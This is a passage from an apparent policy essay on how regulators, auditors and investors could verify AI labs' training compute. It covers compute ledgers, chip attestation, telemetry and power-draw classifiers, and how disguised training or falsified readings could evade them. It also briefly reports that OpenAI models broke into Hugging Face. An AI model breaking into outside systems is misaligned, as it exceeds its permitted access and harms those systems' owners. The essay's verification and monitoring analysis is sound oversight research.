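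The OpenAI agreements cover unreleased models and training runs to a surprising extent. METR's task is the most relevant here because it concerns one specific run and includes checkpoints from different stages of training. An assessor who examines them can be fairly confident that the run took place and what kind of run it was. But OpenAI's list of what assessors may see consists of models, code, data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations with staff. It does not mention billing records or chip-hours, so METR could finish its work without learning how much computing power the run used, or whether OpenAI had done a larger run of a different type.

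Transluce's terms would be almost useless at SSI. They forbid publishing results about internal-only models, and all of SSI's models so far are internal, so an assessor could study them but not publish any results.

### How independent an assessor can be

Donations give Transluce and METR some freedom from the companies they assess, but also limit how many labs they can cover. This is still a better arrangement than that of most financial auditors, whose clients pay them. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favor, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

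The lab has much more power over appointment and access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, and OpenAI screens the assessors' individual staff, much as a state can reject an IAEA inspector. A lab that dislikes an assessor's findings can decline to renew the agreement. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may invite one-off assessments when it expects good results. They recommend giving assessors continuous access and letting them see relevant information unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Unannounced visits would also help, although a lab may need time to prepare secure equipment and supervision.

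A contract can make the most difference by setting rules for publication. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and state whether redactions affect their conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block a report entirely, in which case the public would learn only the assessment's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant lab to take part, but it would make every published report less informative, because readers would know that unfavorable ones could have been blocked.

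An assessor who is denied access can say so publicly, as Apollo has done. The announcement can hurt a company that sells to banks and hospitals. A lab without customers, such as SSI, has much less to lose, so its contract with the assessor would have to create the pressure to grant access, for example by requiring that unresolved disputes go to a regulator.

### The audits Illinois requires from 2028

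Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires developers above its revenue threshold to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance each year.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as a public company does with its financial auditor. The sentence that creates the audit duty requires only an independent third party. US financial audit rules require more. Before taking on a client, an audit firm must disclose in writing every relationship that might affect its independence, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. Illinois could adopt similar standards, and California's new laws on verification organizations and AI auditors may increase the number of firms able to meet them.

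The audit covers compliance with the section of SB 315 that sets out the developer's duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor would check whether the company did what it promised in its framework. Since developers have no duty to report their training runs, an auditor could approve a company without counting any chip-hours. A careful auditor would still want some compute figures, because whether the law covers a model depends on how much computation went into it.

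SSI is exempt from these audits because it has no revenue. Choosing which companies to audit by the quality of their models would not help much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, defines frontier AI as systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, and nobody outside SSI can run those tests on its models.

### What employees can report

Employees often know more than any visitor could find out. A lab's engineers know what it trained, and its finance staff know whether it paid a second provider. Any one of them could tell an inspector where to look with a single message.

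The law gives these people limited protection. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude a network engineer. Covered employees can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. California's general whistleblower law protects nearly all employees, but only when they report suspected violations of law. Federal law also lets an employee reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation.

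No US law requires the hypothetical lab to declare a training run, so an undeclared run usually breaks no law. An engineer who told an official about one could therefore lose her job and face a lawsuit over trade secrets. Even if a state only required labs to give notice of large runs, hiding one would become a violation and existing whistleblower protections would apply.

Employees have somewhat better protection if the lab lies to its investors. Securities fraud law covers private companies too, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. If a lab told investors it had used $173 million of computing power for one purpose when it had used it for another, its staff might have a reason to report it to the Commission.

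The chance that someone reports a hidden run also depends on how many employees know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If ten people know, it is under 10 percent. The real numbers are unknown, and employees influence each other, but the effect is large enough to hold even if these assumptions are fairly inaccurate.

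A small lab can also more easily identify who leaked. Its employees may own shares they cannot yet sell, and many will have joined because they believe in the project and its secrecy. Silence from SSI's employees is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an on-site assessor things they have never raised with management, though some will become more guarded around one. Charnock and colleagues also want individual assessors to have whistleblower protection, so that a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent them from reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

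### Why a lab without customers would admit an assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI have customers, regulators and a public reputation to consider. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate on site for six days in July and August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. SSI sells nothing and has had no such public incident. Admitting an assessor would take up SSI's engineers' time and put its secrets at some risk.

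It would also create legal risk. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues conclude that voluntary assessments can penalize the labs that agree to them while shielding those that refuse.

Investors are the most plausible source of pressure, because SSI needs their money. Nvidia obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before it invested, which shows that the lab will give outsiders access in return for a large enough investment. Investors also want some of the same information as regulators. An investor who has paid for hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power has good reason to ask how many chips the lab used, what it used them for, and whether it has other obligations. An investor could require a yearly check by an outside assessor as a condition of the next funding round.

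But investors would commission these checks for themselves and generally prefer to keep the results private. Nvidia, as a shareholder and supplier, would gain little from a public report that SSI had crossed a legal threshold. The checks would help outsiders only if the contract let the assessor send the computing figures to a regulator, or if the regulator could demand a copy.

Insurers have less influence here, though they have made customers safer before. In the 19th century, American companies that insured steam boilers sent their own engineers to inspect the boilers, because preventing explosions saved them money. An insurer might likewise inspect the security and containment of an AI lab that wanted cover against the theft of its model or an attack by an escaped one, but it would have little interest in whether a run used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A well-funded lab could also go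 without insurance.

A lab's contracts could also require an assessor. A government might demand one before giving a lab research money or access to a public supercomputer. A compute provider could write the requirement into its rental terms, although a conflicted provider has reasons not to. Voluntary agreements may also spread. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge covers only signatories, and a signatory could work with an evaluator without disclosing its total computing use.

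Rivals may give SSI a better reason to accept assessors than customers would. If the leading labs agree to slow down, each will want proof that the others are doing so, and SSI could not expect the rest to hold back while it trained in secret. Charnock and colleagues list limits on training compute among the commitments that on-site assessors could verify. A lab that wants such an agreement has to accept assessors itself to get them into its competitors' offices. SSI has this reason only if it thinks it would gain from a general slowdown, and it has less reason to join if it believes it is ahead.

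If none of these reasons persuades the lab to let inspectors in, the government would need a legal right of entry. The simplest version would give inspectors access to the records and staff of any lab that rents or owns more than a set number of chips, regardless of its revenue or which models it releases. A government could still use private assessors under such a law by appointing them itself and charging the lab a fixed fee. The lab could not choose or dismiss them, and the government could hire experts it lacks on its own staff.

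## Audited records of how a lab uses its computing power

An inspector with a right of entry would want to see the lab's compute ledger, the record that assigns each chip-hour to a workload. Labs already have most of the data for this ledger, because their engineers submit jobs to scheduling software that assigns chips to each job and logs when it starts and stops. To turn those logs into evidence, someone has to add up the chip-hours, sort the jobs by purpose and check that no machines are missing from the logs.

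*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for this. Dean and Larsen, members of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, want AI companies to publish how they divide their computing power among different uses, perhaps every two weeks, and to have an independent auditor check the figures. This is meant to let companies slow AI development and prove that they are doing so. On the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping research on more capable models at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

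Records that can show a lab is slowing down can also help show whether it carried out an undeclared training run. In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought that verifiers could already check the amount and allocation of a developer's computing power, or would be able to in the near future, though human auditors would need some access and trust.

### From job logs to published shares

The company first builds a database of all the computing power it uses. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. An entry for a research job must also list the job's owner, code and datasets. An entry for serving a customer must list the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange will later be used for training. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a research entry records 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, the engineer responsible, the training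 script and the mix of web data. Research entries also link to any jobs and AI agents that the job started, and to any agent that started it, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated work back to its origin.

A lab may use several generations of chips, so the company next converts their hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If a newer chip does the work of two H100s, an hour on it counts as two H100 hours. But a chip that is twice as fast as an H100 at one task may be three times as fast at another. Suppose a lab has equal numbers of H100s and newer chips and does all its research on the newer ones. Research then takes 67 percent of its computing power if the ratio is two and 75 percent if it is three. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios. SSI, with Google's TPUs and Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, would need at least two ratios.

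The company then uses AI systems and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on AI capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They concede that the category is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline. SSI says its whole purpose is to build a safe superintelligence, so most of its research would probably count as capabilities work under this rule.

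Idle time needs a separate estimate because a machine without a job leaves no entry in the log. The estimate covers spare machines, downtime and new racks the lab has not started using.

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish, and of how the split of its computing power would change if it cut capabilities work from about two-thirds of the total to a fifth.

| Use of computing power | Before the slowdown | After the slowdown |
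|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A lab without customers would report nothing in the second and third rows, and probably little in the fourth. Nearly all of its disclosure would depend on how it classifies its own research, which is the hardest part to check. It also couldn't shift computing power to serving customers, so a slowdown would mean more safety research or more idle chips.

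The shares alone don't show whether a lab crossed a legal threshold, since 64 percent of 1,000 chips and 64 percent of a million chips look the same. A regulator would also need the total number of chip-hours and the size of the largest runs. A lab could give these figures to the regulator privately, which would reveal less to rivals than publishing them.

The rules for counting compute can matter as much as whether a lab reports it honestly. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend on a model's cost or computation. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to reduce gaming, produce consistent results across companies and jurisdictions, and avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. For example, if misuse classifiers counted as capabilities work, a lab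 under a compute cap would have a reason to run fewer of them.

### What the auditor adds

Besides the shares, each disclosure would explain how the company and its auditor reached them, estimate the error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the computing power in that category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project (1 − 0.9^30). At 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Five independent samples would raise it to 95 percent, so frequent disclosures help. However, the company writes the descriptions, so someone has to compare them with the code.

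An auditor can trust the ledger's scheduler logs more than its "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" labels. The lab needs the logs to run its cluster, which makes them similar to a provider's billing records. The labels exist only because outsiders asked for them, so an auditor should spend most of the time checking those.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where a false statement carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a direct legal duty. They expect the risk of a penalty to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully. Neither the SB 53 framework nor financial disclosures would cover SSI, because it has no revenue and, unlike a listed company, does not publish accounts. Requiring a ledger from SSI would take a separate law or a condition in an investment contract.

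Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that more robust auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure. They worry most about computing power being left out of the ledger and capabilities work being recorded in the wrong category, partly because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie.

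The 6 percent figure comes from their reasoning about what could go wrong, and real audits might do better or worse. Its importance depends on the size of the lab. If it means 6 percent of all chip-hours, it equals 2,400 of the hypothetical lab's 40,000 H100s. At 34 percent utilization, those chips would need almost four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. At a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, which could do the same in 57 days. An auditor of a large company should therefore report the error in chip-hours as well as in percent.

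*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* raises a more basic objection, that a verifier who knows only a model's total training computation, or how a cluster divides its time between training and inference, would have too little evidence to rule out covert development. The essay instead calls for tamper-evident records of individual workloads and separate protection against hidden workloads. It assumes that the two sides are hostile states with the best hacking abilities in the world, a much harder case than a private lab under domestic law. Even so, the objection holds for the published shares. The auditor needs the individual entries behind them, which Dean and Larsen's database would contain.

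### Reconciling one month at the hypothetical lab

The hypothetical lab rents 40,000 H100s, so its provider should bill it for 40,000 × 720 = 28.8 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the ledger the lab gives the auditor accounts for all but 1.4 million of them.

| Ledger entry | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 20.2 | 70% |
| Smaller experiments | 4.0 | 14% |
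| Testing and internal use of models | 1.2 | 4% |
| Idle | 2.0 | 7% |
| Unexplained | 1.4 | 5% |
| Total on the provider's bill | 28.8 | 100% |

At 34 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At that rate, this month's unexplained hours could account for about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the 10^26 threshold. Even at the chip's full 8-bit speed, which no real run achieves, they could account for only about 10^25 FLOP, too little for a separate run above the threshold.

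A training run too large to fit in one month's unexplained hours might fit in several months' worth. If the same number of hours went unexplained every month, the most computation they could have supplied would pass 10^26 FLOP in the eleventh month. A more realistic total for the whole year would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still twice the EU's threshold. The auditor should therefore carry unexplained hours forward instead of starting again from zero each month.

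The labeled entries need checking too. Over three months, the experiments, idle time and unexplained hours add up to 22.2 million chip-hours. That is enough for 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 34 percent utilization, well below the threshold, or 9.5 × 10^25 at 60 percent utilization and 8-bit speed, just below it. An auditor who had confirmed none of these entries could rule out a second large run only by a thin margin. Confirming the idle time would remove more than a quarter of the unconfirmed hours.

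An accurate ledger of chip-hours can still leave the size of the main run uncertain, because the total computation also depends on utilization. The run uses 60.6 million chip-hours over three months, which is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 34 percent utilization but more than 10^26 if utilization exceeds about 46 percent.

The auditor can use the code and data attached to the entry to estimate utilization. If they show a model with 600 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 33 percent. The auditor can compare this with the training speed recorded in the run's logs. All of this evidence comes from the lab, but to support a false figure, the lab would have to keep many detailed records consistent.

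### Totals from outside the lab

The ledger in the example matches one provider's bill, but it could still be incomplete if the lab also rented chips elsewhere. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants auditors to verify the declared machines and also look for others. He thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs both checks, even one that only requires safeguards, because a lab could leave the safeguards off on hidden machines.

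To detect hidden machines, an auditor needs totals that do not come from the lab. When a lab builds its own data center, outside sources for these totals include the chip maker's sales records, the landlord's lease, and the electricity company's meter readings. A 40,000-chip cluster that draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, needs about 56 megawatts. The building and cooling equipment for a cluster that size are visible in satellite images, which the research group Epoch AI uses to estimate the power capacity of large AI data centers.

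Satellite estimates are coarse. A 20 percent error on a 56-megawatt building is about 11 megawatts, enough to power about 8,000 H100s. At 34 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A satellite estimate can therefore reveal that a ledger omits an entire data center, but not that it misstates how the lab used a fifth of its chips. The estimate also measures the site's capacity rather than the number of chips installed, and a building can stand half empty for months after its cooling equipment arrives.

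The main difficulty with a lab that rents is that these sources identify the building, not the tenant. The hypothetical lab's 56 megawatts might be a small part of a 500-megawatt campus that belongs to a cloud company and serves dozens of customers. The chip sale, the lease and the electricity account would all be in the name of the cloud company or its landlord. If the lab moved out and another customer moved in, overhead images would look the same. A lab can also rent a second cluster in an existing building, which an observer watching for new construction would miss.

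As far as the public record shows, SSI is in this position. Google's data centers hold TPUs for many customers, and satellite images could not show which ones SSI uses.

An auditor could also compare the lab's recorded total of computing power with what its funding could buy, but for SSI this check is very loose. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the $7 billion that SSI has reportedly raised would buy 3.5 billion H100-hours, enough for about 42 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Payments to each provider would be much more useful, and an auditor could find them in the lab's bank records.

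Financial auditors check a company's cash by asking its banks for the balances directly. An auditor of a compute ledger could do something similar for a lab that rents chips, by having the lab authorize every large compute provider to disclose whether the lab is a customer and how many chip-hours it has used. Few companies can rent out tens of thousands of advanced chips, so the list would be short, though resellers would make it longer. Some of the providers would be conflicted, but one that falsely denied having the lab as a customer would still have to explain the payments, the contract and any machines it could not account for. Its total sales at a site also should not exceed what the building can hold. Satellite and electricity estimates can therefore help verify renting labs' records by limiting how much computing power all the tenants together could have used.

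### G42's monitored clusters

The US government similarly wants to know who uses particular chips in the United Arab Emirates, where it worries that China or another adversary might gain access to American technology. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, needs US approval to import the most advanced chips. In February 2026, it announced a system to monitor them.

Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that G42 plans to build monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking into its infrastructure to give a continuous view of how it uses the chips. G42 says the chips will operate in a "Regulated Technology Environment" that it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. It promises to screen staff, control physical and remote access, keep regulated systems separate from others, and log activity continuously.

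Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee. He called it a voluntary pilot for a possible model in which a large company tracks its chips and verifies their end users. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone had improper access to the clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

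End-user verification would provide the tenant's name, which a satellite image doesn't show. If every large US provider kept such records, an auditor could ask for all the clusters SSI had used and compare them with SSI's ledger to help check that it is complete. Location checks would also help by making it harder for a large group of chips to disappear from the records.

But G42's system serves a narrower purpose than a compute ledger. Export controls mainly concern who has the chips and whether that user is allowed to have them, so an approved customer could train a model of any size without triggering an export-control alert. The logs might be detailed enough to estimate the size of a run, but someone would have to decide to use them for that.

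G42 is also a weak example of independent monitoring, because it is building the system around its own machines. It is an AI company that operates clusters, so it has the same kinds of interest in the results as a conflicted cloud provider. Two governments are involved, which makes the arrangement stronger than self-reporting, but the UAE wants the project to succeed and the US government has promoted it. Independent monitoring would require an outside organization that could take the original logs, test the equipment and report a violation without G42's permission.

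*Verifying The Stack* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026) proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of the system for deploying American AI abroad. Alvarez & Marsal is a consulting firm with a commercial stake in the idea, which the paper discloses. The firm advertises services that include designing export-ready AI systems, verifying their controls and producing tamper-evident logs (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026). The paper leaves open the important questions of how to accredit monitors, control their conflicts of interest, avoid dependence on a few firms and assign liability. A firm that designs a client's controls and then verifies them would be checking its own work, which US rules generally forbid a financial auditor to do for a listed company.

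The G42 case is a better precedent for how governments can obtain monitoring than for how to make that monitoring independent. G42 accepted the formally voluntary conditions because it wanted chips that required US permission. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes an earlier US program that approved data center operators in advance to receive advanced chips if they followed strict compliance measures. A lab that rents machines inside the United States needs no export license, so the government would have to attach another condition to the chips, such as requiring every large provider to keep end-user records.

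### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has made a claim that a ledger could test. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive published an essay on how to slow AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

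In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader doubted that the pause was real and asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause.

A complete compute ledger would show whether any large pre-training job ran between November and January and, if not, what the chips did instead, such as refining existing models. It could not prove that Anthropic would otherwise have started a job in November. An auditor would need older evidence for that, such as a reservation of chips for that month or a dated project plan.

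The auditor would also have to decide what counts as pre-training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and expects it to make up some of the lost time. A small test run can use the same code as the real one. The clearest solution would be for Anthropic to state in advance the largest run it will allow before January, in chip-hours or FLOP.

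Even a good audit might miss a substantial run at a company of this size. If Anthropic had the equivalent of a million H100s, a 6 percent error would amount to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP over six weeks. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a run small enough to fall within that error could produce an important model. The next frontier run would probably use a much larger share of the company's chips and be harder to overlook.

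An auditor could use a ledger to test another of Anthropic's promises more directly. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the 14 days after training it. In Dean and Larsen's database, each entry for internal use records the model's name and links to any research jobs it launched, so an auditor could search the entries from those 14 days for the new model's name.

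That promise may also matter more than the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In his group's model, waiting 14 days after every new AI model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Auditors with a ledger that covered only large training runs would therefore be able to verify the announcement, but they would miss most of the activity that determines how fast Anthropic advances.

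Anthropic does not appear to have announced any outside check of the delay, and Rojas, Lotz and ABC News report none. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research covered October and came out more than three weeks before the announcement. METR's team at Anthropic could probably see whether a large run had started, but confidentiality terms might keep the team from publishing the evidence.

US securities law gives investors some protection against a false claim by penalizing listed companies for materially misleading statements. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so Amodei has a reason to be accurate about the dates. But this incentive doesn't give outsiders a record of how many chip-hours went to pre-training in December.

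## Measurements from chips, power and network cables

A compute ledger comes from the lab's own software, so the lab can falsify it. Evidence from the hardware is harder to falsify. Chips can sign reports about their own configuration, training produces a recognizable pattern in a cluster's power draw, and data has to travel over cables that an outsider can tap. Each method still requires trusting someone, such as the company that made the chip, the person who reads the sensor or the crew that installed the tap. When a lab rents its machines, the trusted party may again be the cloud provider.

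### Signed reports from the chip

An attestation is a signed statement that a stated computation ran on stated equipment. A person can make one, but so can a chip, using a secret key that the chip's owner normally cannot read. Chips do this with the help of a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and even from the machine's owner. Nvidia has offered one in its data center chips since the H100. A check works roughly like this:

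1. In the factory, the maker gives the chip a unique secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the firmware and settings it loads. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from data, and it changes completely if any part of the data changes.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number and the hashes in a report and signs it with the secret key.
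4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of approved software. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.

A valid attestation report establishes that a genuine chip started with known firmware. If the protected environment also covers the lab's program, the report can show which program the lab loaded. But it does not count FLOP or provide information about chips that nobody queried. Compute accounting would also require trusted firmware that logs the chip's work and signs the log. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that attested monitoring firmware does not exist yet.

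Physical access to the hardware weakens the protection. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. Nvidia's protected mode relies on such processors. In a rented data center, the provider has physical access and the lab usually doesn't, so a lab would probably need the provider's help to cheat with such an attack.

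### Whether the chip maker's stake matters

An attestation ultimately depends on trusting a component or company, called the root of trust. Here it is the chip maker, which issues the certificates, writes the firmware and publishes the approved hashes. SSI's chip makers, Nvidia and Google, already have conflicts of interest, so relying on attestation instead of the cloud provider still means trusting a conflicted company.

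Nvidia could hide a run for SSI by certifying a key for a chip that does not exist, or by approving firmware that signs false reports. Either would require several engineers and would risk Nvidia's standing with every bank and government that relies on the same certificates. Even a $5 billion stake, the figure Evertiq reported, is small compared with that business, so outright forgery for one lab seems unlikely.

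Inaction by the chip maker is more plausible. The maker decides what its chips can measure. If Nvidia never builds a trusted counter of operations, its customers remain hard to monitor, but nobody can accuse the company of lying.

The conflict is worse for TPUs. A signed report from a TPU would add little to Google's billing records, because Google also controls the chip's firmware and could falsify both. SSI's new Vera Rubin systems may be less exposed to this problem. If a company independent of Nvidia operates them, Nvidia and the operator would have to cooperate to give a false account.

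*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not rely on vendors' attestation. It concerns agreements between rival states, which would have to worry about sabotage during manufacturing. Researchers have shown that someone can plant a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

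A US regulator checking a US lab can probably accept more risk, so attestation is a useful check on the operator's records as long as the chip maker and the operator are different companies.

### Readings from the chips' own sensors

Nvidia's chips continually report their power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Data center operators collect these readings, called telemetry, to keep their machines running. The readings contain none of the customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether these readings are enough to tell when a chip is training a model.

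The two researchers took nine readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. In 867 of the runs the chips were training. In the rest they were doing inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining or video work, or sitting idle. To detect training, the researchers fitted a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 400). Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of everything else. In a separate test it was more than 99 percent accurate on chip models that were not in its examples, so a regulator might not have to refit it for every new chip.

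Training is recognizable partly because it takes more computation per token than inference. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to predict the next token. Training does the same and then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more. The total gives the common rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 general ways over five rounds, refitting the classifier after each round. The classifier was right 92 percent of the time on average against types of disguise it had not been fitted on. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguises, which exploited knowledge of how it worked. Disguised training on several chips at once was easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or better, because the chips have to exchange data. That is encouraging for detecting frontier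 runs, although the largest machine tested had only eight chips.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine, but whoever controls the software that collects them can replace them with fake ones. The proposal for a follow-up project, Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, describes weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in any operating system that runs alongside the training. The project would add separate sensors, including microphones, a thermal camera and magnetic sensors.

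The verifier has to trust different parties depending on who owns the machines. A lab that owns its cluster controls all the software on it. Rahman and Tajdari say that the method then needs chips with tamper-resistant readings, signed transmission of those readings, and monitoring software that the owner cannot replace. A lab that rents usually controls only its own programs, and the provider collects the telemetry. Verifying SSI's work on TPUs would therefore depend on Google's honesty. Some providers give the lab control of whole machines, including the operating system, in which case the lab could alter the readings too.

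An examiner should ask the provider for its original readings and run the classifier independently. Like billing records, the readings are more trustworthy than the provider's conclusions about a customer.

The hypothetical lab says that it was training a model, so a classifier would add little about the main run and would be more useful for checking other entries in the ledger. In the example month, the lab listed 3.2 million chip-hours as idle time or as testing and internal use, and no chip should look as if it was training during those hours. But the classifier could not tell an ordinary experiment from part of a second large run, since both are training.

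### Meters that belong to the verifier

A verifier can bypass the operator's software by measuring electric current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe picks up the magnetic field around the cables, so nobody has to alter the chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it was not trained on. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters.

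Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. For the remaining disguise, the rate was 48 to 88 percent, and an extra rule raised it to at least 98 percent. The verifier would need physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site.

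These classifiers have to learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different kind of monitor on the same type of chip. It learned only from declared work, in this case inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day it caught all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

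The weak point is the set of recordings that defines normal activity for the monitor. If the set leaves out something the operator legitimately does, the alarm may sound almost constantly, which at least reveals the mistake. If the set includes training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore wants verifiers to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the alarm with known training.

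The hypothetical lab would have to declare its pre-training run and every experiment. Kimpson used one small model on one chip and did not include training in the declared work, so it is unclear whether the method could tell one training job from another. It might suit a three-month run that repeats the same steps, but it seems a poor fit for researchers who try something new every day. Manifund's budget allows $150 for one probe of this kind, so 40,000 probes would cost $6 million, not including the recording equipment.

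A single meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper. In large training runs, the chips all compute at the same time and then exchange results, in a cycle of about a second. Power falls by around 30 percent during the exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this cycle using a sonar method that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. From five-minute recordings, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs only two readings per second. The strongest disguise they found let 13 percent of runs escape detection for a whole day, but in a small test it nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model.

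All the power data came from simulations, because the researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility, and they had to write their own model of how inference uses power. Equipment that evens out a data center's load to protect the electricity grid could hide the rhythm in power use. On a shared site, the meter would also pick up other customers' training. The hypothetical lab's 56 megawatts would be about 11 percent of a 500-megawatt campus, below the smallest share simulated, 20 percent. A meter on the lab's own supply lines would work better.

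The rhythm does not reveal how large a run is. Total electricity use might seem to, since every operation takes energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on how much hidden work this uncertainty allows:

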